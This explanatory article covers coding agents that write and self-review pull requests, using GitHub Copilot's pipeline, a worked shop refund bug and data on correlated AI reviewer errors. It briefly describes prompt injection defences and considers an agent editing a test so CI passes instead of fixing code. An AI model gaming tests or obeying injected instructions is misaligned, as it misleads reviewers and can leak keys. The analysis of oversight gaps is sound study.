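# Coding agents that open and review their own pull requests: code review, accountability and trust in software delivery

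## Pull requests, code review and coding agents

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before they join the team's shared code. Part of that checking is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the changes and comments on them. Until recently, people both wrote and reviewed the code. Now coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task, edit files, run commands and submit the result by themselves, write much of it, and other AI systems do some of the reviewing. How much this matters depends on how changes reached customers before agents and on what teams wanted from a colleague's review.

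### The life of a small fix

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The shop's code is kept in a *repository*, which stores the files and a record of every earlier version. The version customers use comes from the repository's main *branch*, or line of development. To fix the error, a developer creates a separate branch, where mistakes affect nobody else.

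The fault turns out to be one missing character. The code reads `if total > 50` and should read `if total >= 50`. The developer corrects the line, adds a short test that places an order of exactly £50, and saves both as a *commit*, a recorded step with a message, a date and an author's name. Comparing the new branch with the main one gives the *diff*, a line-by-line list of what has gone and what has come in. The developer then opens a pull request, which puts the diff on a web page with a description and room for discussion. (Staff at Meta, the company behind Facebook, call the whole proposed change a diff.)

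Opening the pull request starts *continuous integration* (CI), in which a server builds the program with the change and runs the project's tests. The server may also run static analysers, programs that look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a case study of Google, reports 110 such analysers attached to the company's review tool. The results appear on the pull request as passes and failures. A passing test shows only that the program gave the result the test checks for. If no test had covered an order of exactly £50, the original fault would have passed.

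Meanwhile, a colleague reads the diff and asks, in a comment on the changed line, whether the basket page makes the same comparison. It does, so the developer fixes that too in a second commit, and CI runs again. She then records an *approval*, a statement from her account that this version of the change may be merged. Google's reviewers write "LGTM", for "looks good to me".

The *merge gate* is the set of conditions that a platform enforces before it accepts a change, and it determines whether a reviewer's approval is required or only advisory. Sadowski and colleagues report that the project behind Google's Chromium browser accepts a change only after explicit approval and an automatic check that the program still builds. CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool from the same period, let authors proceed without any approval.

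Once the change passes the gate, the developer *merges* it into the main branch. Customers still have the old version until *deployment*, when the company installs the new one on the machines that serve them. Suppose refunds then start to go wrong because the accounting system still follows the old rule. The quickest remedy is usually a *revert*, a further change that undoes the merge. Researchers often count reverts to measure bad changes, but the measure is rough because teams also revert sound changes that were badly timed, and they repair many faulty ones with another fix instead.

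### What review is for

The oldest purpose of review is finding defects. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out a formal procedure that IBM had tried on its own systems. Four people took part: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They studied the material alone, then met for up to two hours at a time while one of them, usually the coder, explained every branch of the logic to the others. The team noted errors but did not try to solve them, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. The moderator later checked that the author had fixed every error.

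A full inspection of systems code took four people a combined 90 to 100 hours. Fagan argued that the time was well spent, since an error cost 10 to 100 times more to repair late in a project than early, and in one IBM component he measured a 23% gain in coding productivity after counting the time spent on inspection. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements found 82% of the errors known after testing and six months of use. That figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it comes from one program by two programmers.

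Few teams could spare the time for review meetings. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how code review moved away from them. Fagan had believed that reviewers found far more errors in the meeting than while reading beforehand. A later study found that reviewers caught most defects during the reading, and another found no significant difference between groups that met and groups that did not. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache were too scattered to meet, so they reviewed one another's changes by email. Google introduced an internal review tool in 2006, and GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularized the pull request.

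The lighter kind of review seems to do less of the defect-finding that Fagan wanted. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Another 29% suggested improvements to working code, such as clearer names or the removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with small logic errors much like the shop's missing character, and five dealt with security.

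These percentages describe what reviewers write about, not the share of defects they catch. A reviewer could find every bug in a change and still comment mostly on style. But Bacchelli and Bird had other reasons to think that review fell short. Their interviewees complained about colleagues who commented on formatting and missed real mistakes, and said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed.

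Google, by contrast, introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, with finding bugs as an added benefit, one of its first employees told Sadowski and colleagues. The study's logs of about 9 million reviewed changes showed a very light process, in which the median change modified 24 lines, had one reviewer, and got through review in under four hours. In a survey of engineers about a change they had recently submitted, all 44 who replied agreed that review at Google was valuable, and two said that the comments had found a bug.

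The 44 employees surveyed may just have been polite about their employer's practice, but Google's logs also show some of the teaching that the founders had in mind. Developers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones, and over time people came to know many files they had reviewed but never edited. At Microsoft, developers sometimes added a whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer just so that everyone would hear of the change.

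Developers also use review to debate design, although it isn't the ideal time because someone has already written the code by the time a pull request exists. For 17% of Microsoft's programmers, hearing of a better solution was the main reason to review. At Google, some teams wanted to settle the design before the first review and others wanted to work it out during review, which caused friction.

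The remaining purposes of review concern authority. A review makes someone besides the author answerable for the change. At Google, an owner of the files concerned, who looks after that part of the program, must approve each change. Microsoft's managers wanted review partly so that nobody could change the code "secretly". Companies that handle money or sensitive data often formalise this as *separation of duties*, a rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who authorises it. The rule guards against fraud as well as error, and a reviewer can satisfy it without finding any bugs.

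When a person reviews a change, the same half-hour of reading helps catch defects, gives a second person some knowledge of the code, and makes someone else partly answerable for it, so the team has little reason to ask which of these it wants from review. A team using an AI reviewer has to ask, because even a program that caught every defect would not provide the other two.

### From suggested lines to whole changes

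The first widely used AI coding tools suggested the next few words or the rest of a function as a developer typed, and the developer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Chat assistants later wrote longer passages of code for people to copy and paste. In both cases, a person put the code together, ran the program and dealt with whatever broke.

An agent can run the tests, read the error messages, alter the code and try again on its own before anybody looks. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrival of agents as a category of tool to the first half of 2025, and describes products such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as able to produce a complete pull request from a written description of a task. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the number of lines each of its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021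 to 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when the company's models started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when they could work alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

An AI company that sells a coding agent is not a typical employer, but the wider figures have moved in the same direction. GitHub published new figures in October 2026 alongside its *Octoverse* report (2026), an annual survey of activity on the platform. According to EconoTimes's article on them, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, more than 40% of the total and up from 17% in March. These range from drafts that a developer rewrote to changes that nobody touched, so the figure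 measures how often agents start the work and is little help in judging how closely people follow it.

### Assumptions that agents upset

The pull request developed when people wrote nearly all changes, and much of its usefulness depends on facts about people that nobody had to state.

Code review depends on the author understanding the change. In Fagan's inspections, the team found errors while the coder explained the logic aloud. When a diff puzzled reviewers at Microsoft, they wrote to the author or, in 20% to 40% of cases, went to see the author in person. One manager there thought that having to explain code to peers did more good than the review that followed. A developer who submits an agent's work may have read it no more closely than the reviewer has. The reviewer can ask the agent and may get a good answer, but a new session with no record of the earlier work has to infer the reasons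 from the code, much as the reviewer would. Review comments also teach less, because an agent won't carry them over to later changes, as a new colleague would, unless somebody adds them to its instructions.

Review also has to take much less time than writing. In the Google study, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median time spent reviewing was 2.6 hours. Dividing the medians gives a rough estimate of 40 minutes per review. This workload fits easily into a working week because human authors need time to write each change, which limits how many arrive. If agents multiplied the number of changes by ten, and the same number of reviewers took the same care, the median reviewer would face 26 hours of review a week. Kamalı and colleagues argue that each change also takes more effort to review, citing evidence that AI-generated contributions go through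 more rounds of review than human ones. A tenfold increase is plausible. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company was merging over 30,000 changes a day by September, up from about 2,500 in May. By comparison, Google's 25,000 developers made about 20,000 each workday at the time of the 2018 study.

A merge gate that requires a second person's approval can check only that the author and reviewer used different accounts. For years that was a reasonable proxy for two people. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) looked for public signs of an agent, such as a signature on a commit, in 1,990 recent pull requests and found them on 17.8%, far below GitHub's 40%. The two counts cover different pull requests and different dates, but part of the gap probably comes from agents working under a developer's own identity, which Amplifying describes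 as common for agents that run inside a code editor. The record then names a person as the author of code they may never have read. Giving the agent its own account corrects the attribution, but unless the platform has a rule against it, the developer who set the task can then approve the agent's code and meet the two-account requirement with no other person involved.

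## How an agent turns a task into a pull request

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, first called Copilot coding agent, is a useful example because GitHub has published an account of every stage of its work. That account is a vendor's description of what the product does, and it contains little about how often the result is right. GitHub records Copilot as the author of each commit the agent makes and the person who set the task as co-author.

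To see what each stage contributes, suppose the online shop that charged wrongly for delivery also has a bug in its refunds. When customers use a discount code and then return one item, the shop refunds the item's full price instead of the discounted price they paid.

### From issue to plan

The shop's staff record the problem as an *issue*, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests. It reads: "Refunds ignore discount codes. If a customer returns one item, refund what they actually paid for it." A developer assigns the issue to Copilot from the same menu she would use to assign it to a colleague.

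The agent receives the issue's title and description, the comments posted so far, and any extra instructions from the developer. It doesn't receive anything added to the issue later, so GitHub tells users to put new information on the pull request instead. An hour after the assignment, someone in the shop's accounts department comments on the issue that the shop spreads a discount over the items in proportion to their prices. The agent never receives this comment, which would have prevented the error that follows.

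GitHub also doesn't show the agent comments from people without write access (permission to change the repository) or text hidden in an issue's formatting, because an attacker could use either to slip instructions to the agent, a technique known as prompt injection.

GitHub creates a temporary, isolated computing environment for each session and destroys it afterwards, according to its *Application card* for Copilot agents. The environment runs on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs that many projects also use for CI. The agent can change files and run the program there without touching the live shop. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorised addresses, which makes it harder for the agent to leak code. The agent cannot use the passwords and keys that the repository keeps for its other automated jobs unless someone adds them to a separate store for the agent. According to GitHub's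 *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes, and each task can produce only one pull request, on one branch of one repository.

Isolation protects the shop but also limits what the agent can test. For example, one of the shop's tests logs in to a practice copy of the accounts. The agent doesn't have the password, so that test has to wait for CI.

The agent next searches the code and reads the repository's *custom instructions*, plain-language files in which a team explains how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. These instructions are often in a file named AGENTS.md, which GitHub's AI reviewer also reads. Administrators can exclude certain files from other Copilot features, but the cloud agent does not apply these exclusions and can read and change the files.

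In the shop's repository, the code that prints invoices already contains a function, `split_discount`, that follows the proportional rule. The agent searches for "refund", finds the refund code and never opens the invoice code. A line in the instructions telling agents to use `split_discount` for all such calculations would probably have prevented the mistake.

A developer who starts the agent from its panel on GitHub's website can ask for a written plan and revise it before the agent opens a pull request. A plan that said "Divide the discount equally among the items" would have looked wrong to anyone who knew the shop's rule. But when a developer assigns the agent an issue, as in this example, it goes straight to a pull request.

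### A wrong fix and a test that passes

The old code refunds `item.price`. The agent replaces this with `item.price - order.discount / len(order.items)`, which divides the order's discount by the number of items and subtracts the result from the item's price. It also writes a test in which a customer buys two £30 lamps with £6 off the order, returns one, and should get £27 back. The agent runs the test on the old code, which refunds £30 and fails, then on the new code, which refunds £27 and passes.

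£27 is the correct refund for a lamp, but the formula is wrong. Because the lamps cost the same, an equal split and a proportional split give the same answer. If an order contains a £50 coat and a £10 scarf, again with £6 off, the shop's rule puts £5 of the discount on the coat and £1 on the scarf. A customer should therefore get £45 for returning the coat or £9 for returning the scarf, but the new code refunds £47 or £7. The project's older test, which returns a whole order and checks the total, also passes because £47 and £7 add up to the £54 the customer paid.

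A unit test like the agent's runs a small piece of the program on an input and passes if the output matches an expected result. It misses untested cases, such as the delivery order of exactly £50, and it cannot detect an error in the expected result. If the code and the test have the same author, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. For example, someone who believes that a discount is divided equally among items has no reason to test items with different prices.

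Human programmers make the same mistake, but it may be harder to notice when an agent makes it. An agent can keep revising the code and the test until they agree, in which case a passing test is weak evidence that either matches what the shop wants. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, as the lamp test did, is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the change fixed the case in the test.

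The better safeguard is an expected result supplied by someone other than the agent. GitHub's *Application card* describes an ideal issue as having a clear problem description, complete acceptance criteria (the conditions a solution must meet) and hints about which files to change. If the staff had included the example of the coat, the scarf and the £9 refund in the issue, the agent could have turned it into a test, which its formula would have failed.

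### What the automatic scans can detect

By default, the agent runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags untidy or suspicious code. It also runs GitHub's security scans and an AI review. It tries to fix any problems these find before it stops work and asks a person to review the change, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026).

Many projects also have a *type check*, which scans the source code and lists places where part of the program receives the wrong kind of value, such as a line that subtracts a customer's name from a price. GitHub's list of built-in tools does not include a type check, so the agent can be relied on to run one only if the project includes it in its tests or linting. The refund formula passes because every value in it is an amount of money or a count of items, and it would still pass if it added the discount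 instead of subtracting it.

The security scans became automatic in October 2025, when GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced three of them. The most elaborate is CodeQL, a static analyser that turns source code into a database and runs queries on it to find known kinds of weakness. One query traces whether text typed into a web page can reach a database command unaltered, which would let an attacker issue commands. CodeQL then produces a list of alerts that point to particular lines of code.

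CodeQL can report only weaknesses that a query describes, and it is poorly suited to rules specific to one business. Suppose the refund page let any customer claim a refund on somebody else's order. The code might match no suspicious pattern. It would lack a comparison between two account numbers, and a general-purpose query cannot establish that this shop needed one there.

*Secret scanning* searches the text of a change for passwords, access tokens and API keys, the codes that let one program use another's services. It reports the location of each suspected secret. It works best on keys with a recognisable format and can miss a password made of ordinary words. It also doesn't show whether a program that stores its keys properly will later print one in a log.

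The third scan checks *dependencies*, the packages of other people's code that a program uses. It looks up the name and version of each package the agent has added in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. According to GitHub, the scan covers malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical. It therefore leaves out less severe vulnerabilities, packages the project already had, and flaws that nobody has published. A clean result also does not show that the agent chose a suitable package or used it correctly.

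The refund change adds no package, contains no key and has no code that CodeQL flags, so it passes every scan. The scans check for things that would be wrong in almost any program, but dividing a discount equally is wrong only because this shop has a different rule.

### The agent's review of its own change

An AI review has a better chance of catching such an error because it considers what the code means. The agent submits its change to Copilot code review, an AI reviewer that GitHub also offers for people's pull requests, and revises the code in response to the comments. The reviewer uses the diff, surrounding context such as the pull request's title and description, and the team's custom instructions. GitHub (2026) describes a session in which the agent learned from this review that its code for joining pieces of text was too complicated, and simplified it before the pull request opened.

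GitHub calls this step self-review, but the writer and the reviewer may be different models. A developer can often choose the model that writes the code, while GitHub chooses the mix of models that reviews it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), reviews at the "Balanced" level of effort now use three models, and another model combines their findings. Since September 2026, the AI reviewer has also been able to build the program, run tests and execute short scripts of its own, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub announced both changes for code review in general and did not say whether the review inside an agent's session works the same way.

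An AI reviewer that could run scripts might well test the coat-and-scarf example and get a refund of £7, but it would still need a reason to expect £9. If it looked beyond the diff and found `split_discount`, it could point out that the shop's invoices and refunds followed different rules. If it had only the issue and the diff, it would be relying on the same ambiguous sentence that misled the agent, plus a passing test. GitHub warns that its AI reviewer misses some problems, especially in large or complex changes, and reports others that do not exist. Suppose the reviewer in this example asks only for a clearer variable name, and the agent makes that change and moves on.

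### Description, comments and failed checks

The agent opens its pull request as a *draft*, which marks the work as unfinished. When its first run ends, it updates the description to list its changes and summarize how it handled any problems the scans found. It then asks the developer for a review. In the shop's pull request, the description reads "Refunds now deduct each item's share of the discount." That sentence describes both the correct formula and the wrong one, so someone who read only the description and the test results would have no reason to doubt the code.

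A second developer, who knows the shop's rule, reads the formula itself and spots the error. She could also have seen in the session log, which every commit message links to, that the agent had looked only at the refund code. She writes a comment asking for a proportional split and a test with the coat and the scarf. The comment has to include "@copilot". The agent once treated ordinary comments on its pull requests as requests, but GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* announced that the agent would respond only when someone with write access mentioned it by name. Colleagues can therefore argue about a change without setting off more edits.

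Her comment starts a new session that keeps context from the earlier one. The agent switches to `split_discount`, adds the test and pushes another commit.

The developers now let CI run, and the accounting test fails. The agent couldn't run this test itself because it didn't have the password. The test places an order for three £20 items with £10 off, so the customer pays £50. The refund for each item rounds to £16.67, so refunding all three returns £50.01, a penny more than the customer paid. One of the developers clicks "Fix with Copilot" on the failed job, and the agent starts a session to investigate.

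The agent could adjust the last refund to account for the extra penny, or it could change the test to allow a penny's difference. CI would pass in both cases, so whoever reviews the new commit has to check whether the agent changed the code or the test. If it changed the test, the reviewer also has to check whether the shop's accountants can accept the difference.

The agent can also resolve *merge conflicts*, which arise when two branches change the same lines in different ways. It combines the two versions, confirms that the build, tests and linter still pass, and asks the developer to check the result. Here too, passing tests don't guarantee that the code is correct, because two changes that work separately can fail together in a way that no test covers.

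### What the agent may not do by default

GitHub lets the agent push to a single branch, either a new one for the task or the branch of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help. The agent cannot run Git commands directly, and it is subject to the repository's protections and required checks. It cannot mark its draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The developer who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either, so in the shop the approval has to come from her colleague or someone else on the team.

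The agent can run tests in its temporary environment at any time. But when it pushes a commit, the repository's own *workflows*, the automated jobs that run on GitHub Actions, including CI, do not start until someone with write access presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code a maintainer would want to look at before running it.

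The caution makes sense because running a test runs whatever code it contains. A workflow may have the keys to deploy the shop's website or permission to change the repository. If the agent had followed a malicious instruction or made a bad mistake, a few lines in a test file could leak or misuse those keys before anyone had considered whether to merge the change. GitHub advises people to inspect the proposed changes before they approve the run, and to watch especially for edits in the folder that defines the workflows.

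Neither the agent nor the team can find out whether the full set of tests passes until somebody is free to approve the run. A repository administrator can remove this wait by turning off the setting "Require approval for workflow runs", so that jobs start as soon as the agent pushes. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The risk is small if the team's CI holds no keys and can only read the repository, but it could be large if the same workflow both tests and deploys.

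Administrators can also switch off individual scans or the AI review, for example because CodeQL takes too long on a large project. If a repository has a rule that the agent cannot satisfy, such as one that accepts commits only from named authors, GitHub blocks the agent unless an administrator exempts it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a separate setting, off by default, lets Copilot code review approve pull requests. Two repositories that use the same agent can therefore have quite different safeguards, and a reader cannot tell which checks ran from the agent's name on a pull request.

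Teams can also build their own workflows with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as jobs on GitHub Actions. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with limited permissions make the changes. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that this protection does not cover workflows that grant write access directly or add custom jobs.

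### How other agents differ

Other coding agents follow much the same loop, but they differ in where they run and when they involve a person. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex can work inside GitHub, where their code has gone through the same three security scans as Copilot's since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). Outside GitHub, the checks depend on the product and how the team has set it up. Claude Code began as a program for the developer's own terminal, where it asks permission to edit files and run commands unless the developer has granted it in advance. Once permitted, it can use any passwords and network access available on the developer's machine, so it might have been able to run the shop's accounting test, but a mistake could also do more damage. The cloud version of Codex works in an isolated environment, much as Copilot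 does. When it launched in 2025, the user decided whether to turn the finished work into a pull request. Cognition's Devin came with a web browser in its cloud environment, so it could place an order in a running copy of the shop and return an item, though it would have to pick items with different prices to expose the bug. At launch, Google's Jules presented a plan that the user could read and change before the agent edited any code, so the shop's developers could have rejected the equal split at the start.

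## How reliable AI review is when the same system wrote the code

In the shop's refund fix, one ambiguous sentence led the agent to write a wrong formula and a test that matched it, and the AI review objected to neither. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. According to GitHub, the reviewer has also closed its own comments since September when it finds that a new commit addresses them. Copilot can therefore write a change, review it and decide that its review comments have been addressed.

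The value of an AI review depends partly on how many defects the reviewer can find in general, but more on whether it can find the ones the writer overlooked.

### What a second look can add

Checking code is often easier than writing it, but only for a reviewer who knows what the code should do. To fix the refunds, the agent had to find the right files, choose a formula and fit it into the rest of the program. Anyone who knows the shop's rule about discounts can show that the formula is wrong with a little arithmetic on one order, for a coat and a scarf, but the AI reviewer in the example did not know that rule.

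Chance can also lead a second session to catch a mistake that the first one missed, even though the second is no more capable. A model given the same diff twice will usually produce different comments because it chooses its words partly at random, and a session that happens to open a different file first may go on to examine different code.

A new session also starts without the author's reasoning. By the time the agent finished the refund fix, the text it was working from included its plan, its explanation of the equal split and a passing test, which all made the formula look settled. A reviewer that starts from the issue and the diff has to work out why the code divides by the number of items, and it may find no good reason. But it may also object to something the author did deliberately and for a sound reason. If the reviewer reads the pull request's description, it still picks up some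 of the author's reasoning.

Running the code is the best check a reviewer can make, because the output doesn't depend on any model's opinion. If the program crashes on an empty basket, any reviewer can recognise the fault, even the model that wrote the code. But a reviewer can recognise a wrong amount of money, such as the scarf's £7 refund, only if it has the right amount to compare it with.

### When writer and reviewer miss the same things

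Two sessions of the same model have the same training, so they are likely to share gaps in knowledge and to read ambiguous sentences the same way. If a software library changed its behaviour after the model's training data ended, neither session will have that information unless one of them looks it up. GitHub has seen this effect in its own product, where some bugs remain difficult for a model to flag however many times it reviews a pull request, according to its post *More agents, fewer blind spots* (30 November 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026).

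A short formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose one reviewer misses a defect with probability m₁ and another misses it with probability m₂. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same defects. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance. Multiplying r by the square root gives the extra overlap. The square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations if we score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0.

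If each reviewer misses 30% of defects, the first term is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21. Out of 100 defects, two reviewers with unrelated errors let 9 through. At a correlation of 0.5 they let through 19.5, and at a correlation of 1 they let through 30, as many as one reviewer would alone. The second reviewer then adds nothing, even though it would catch 70% of defects if tested by itself.

In self-review, the coding agent is in effect the first reviewer, because it has already tested and revised its work. The remaining defects are the ones it missed. With the same 30% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the second session catches only 35% of those defects, half its usual rate.

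A less capable reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a second session of the same model misses 30% of defects with a correlation of 0.6, while a weaker model from another company misses 40% with a correlation of 0.1. Paired with the original agent, the second session leaves about 22% of defects undetected and the weaker model about 14%. (When the two miss rates differ, the correlation cannot reach 1, because two reviewers together can't miss more than the better one misses alone.)

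Review sessions that have no contact can still produce correlated results, because some bugs are harder to find than others. GitHub's post gives the example of a reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug. Two independent runs have an 84% chance of finding it between them and three have a 94% chance, following the rule 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for one run and n is the number of runs. The rule holds for one bug with a known p, but not when p is an average over bugs of varying difficulty. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of flagging each bug in one half and a 25% chance of flagging each bug in the other, which also averages 60%. Two runs then find 72% of the bugs and three find 79%. The correlation between two runs is about 0.5, even though the runs are independent for any given bug.

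GitHub reports diminishing returns after the third run of the same reviewer. Extra runs may help even less when the model misreads a requirement. If it misinterprets "refund what they actually paid for it" the same way every time, each run has almost no chance of catching the error.

### Whether models favour their own code

A model may also rate its own work too highly. Researchers call this *self-preference* and usually study it by having a language model grade a set of answers, some of which it wrote.

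Bias is hard to separate from merit. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may give its own answers higher scores because they are better. To separate the two, the paper compares these scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. Suppose a model gives its own refund code 9 out of 10 and a rival's code 6. If the gold judgment of its own code is 8, one point of the gap is bias and the other two reflect a real difference in quality.

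Some of the preference seems to remain after such corrections, including in programming. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that graded answers against lists of criteria. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means that a model treats its own answers like any others and a higher number means that it favours them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when the grading model recognised an answer as its own, and recognition clearly separated the biased cases from the others.

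One proposed explanation is that models favour any familiar text, meaning text whose next word they can easily predict. The study tested this in nine of the models by comparing equally familiar answers. Among the most familiar quarter of answers, the ratio was 1.03 for medical questions but 1.48 for programming, so familiarity does not explain all of the self-preference. Self-preference also grew with answer length in both subjects, as expected if long answers are harder to judge. If the same holds for diffs, self-review will be least trustworthy on large pull requests, which Copilot's reviewer began to accept only in August.

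*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) is more sceptical. It describes a model that beats a much weaker one on every question. That model would be right to prefer its own answers every time, but simply counting its preferences would make it look extremely biased. The paper also notes that in many earlier studies, a model's accuracy on a task correlated with its accuracy in grading that task, and that none of those studies corrected their reported bias for this effect.

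In code review, gaps in a model's knowledge may matter more than bias. A model that cannot work out how an accounting system rounds pennies will probably write that part of the program badly and then miss the mistake when it reviews the code. Its errors as writer and reviewer will be correlated even if it has no preference for its own work. Hiding the author's identity might reduce self-preference, but it would not help a reviewer that lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake. Only a different model, a person or some outside evidence could reveal it.

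None of these studies had a model look for defects in a pull request, and grading an answer differs from searching a diff. A direct test would have several models write changes for the same tasks, then have every model review all the changes without knowing which model wrote them. Hidden tests would identify the faulty changes. If models approved more of their own faulty changes than equally subtle faulty changes by other models, the difference would measure how much less reliable self-review is.

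### Mixing models

GitHub's November post reports something close to such a test, but it varied only the reviewers, not the writer. GitHub used its own benchmark, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced in October. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. GitHub had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 review these changes, sometimes repeating one model and sometimes combining the two, and compared the share of critical bugs each arrangement found at the same cost.

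At $3 per pull request, the best arrangement with a single model found 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best combination of two companies' models found 66.2%. Combining them therefore reduced the number of missed bugs by about an eighth, which is useful but much less than the formula would predict for reviewers whose errors were unrelated. About a third of the critical bugs escaped both companies' models, so a reviewer from a different company is only partly independent.

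The gain may also be slightly overstated. GitHub plotted the best result at each price and included single-model arrangements among the mixed options, so the mixed result could not come out lower. Picking the best of a longer list also tends to raise the score, even when the added arrangements are no better. The post does not give a margin of error or the number of critical bugs in the benchmark. With 219 pull requests, five percentage points could be a fairly small number of bugs.

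GitHub used these experiments to design three levels of review, which differ in how many models they mix. Lite uses four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna. Balanced uses three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra checks and combines the findings. Max is the only level that uses models from more than one company, with four runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, two of Claude Opus 5.5 and two of GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of coding model therefore affects how independent the review is. If a coding agent runs on GPT-6.1 Sol, all three reviewers in a Balanced review of its pull request are the same model that wrote the code. If the agent runs on Claude, the same review, also labeled "three reviewers", comes entirely from another company's models and costs no more.

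### Precision, recall and the number of votes

Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real defects, and *recall* is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. According to GitHub's post, a review tool needs both. If the tool misses real bugs, "nobody trusts its silence", and if it raises too many false alarms, developers stop reading its comments.

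The post illustrates the trade-off between them with a change to a product catalogue. The new code keeps recently viewed products in a cache, a temporary store that saves looking them up again. All three reviewers notice that the code sets the storage time in seconds, but the cache reads it as milliseconds, so entries expire almost at once. Two notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One mistakenly warns that the page will crash if a product doesn't exist, but a file outside the diff already handles that case.

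One way to combine the findings is by vote. If one vote is enough to publish a finding, the developer sees both real bugs and the false alarm, so precision is 67% and recall is 100%. Requiring two votes removes the false alarm, which raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 100%. Requiring all three also removes one of the real bugs, and recall falls to 50%.

Requiring two votes is ideal in this case, but in others it can make the review miss too many bugs. Suppose that each of three independent runs has a 60% chance of flagging a certain bug and a 20% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If a finding needs one vote to be published, the bug appears in 94% of reviews and the false alarm in 49%. If it needs two, the bug appears in 65% of reviews and the false alarm in 10%. The two-vote review raises far fewer false alarms, but it finds the bug only slightly more often than a single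 run would. Voting also works badly if the runs share a mistaken idea about the code, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

The alternative, which GitHub calls agentic aggregation, is to have another agent check each finding, with the ability to open files outside the diff. In the catalogue example, it could read the file that handles missing products and drop the warning. It could also keep a good finding that only one reviewer made. If one of four reviewers had found the `split_discount` function in the shop's invoice code, a vote might have suppressed its comment, but the agent could have confirmed it by opening the invoice file.

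GitHub tried the finished designs on real pull requests, with these results:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of combining findings | Voting | Agent | Agent |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Recall (estimated) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

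The experiments for Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, some of them from outside the company. GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so some of the differences between Max and the others may come from the code under review.

Even Max misses about a third of known issues, and its precision figure doesn't show how much extra reading it creates. Per 100 reviews, Max produces about 54 findings that are not real issues, compared with about 29 for Balanced, simply because it comments more often. It also produces about 34 more high-severity findings per 100 reviews, which at average prices cost roughly $23 each. That is cheap for catching a bug that would have charged customers wrongly for a week, but expensive for code that runs once and is then thrown away. A company that merged 30,000 changes a day, as Anthropic does, would pay about $8,000 a day to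 review them all with Lite and about $278,000 with Max.

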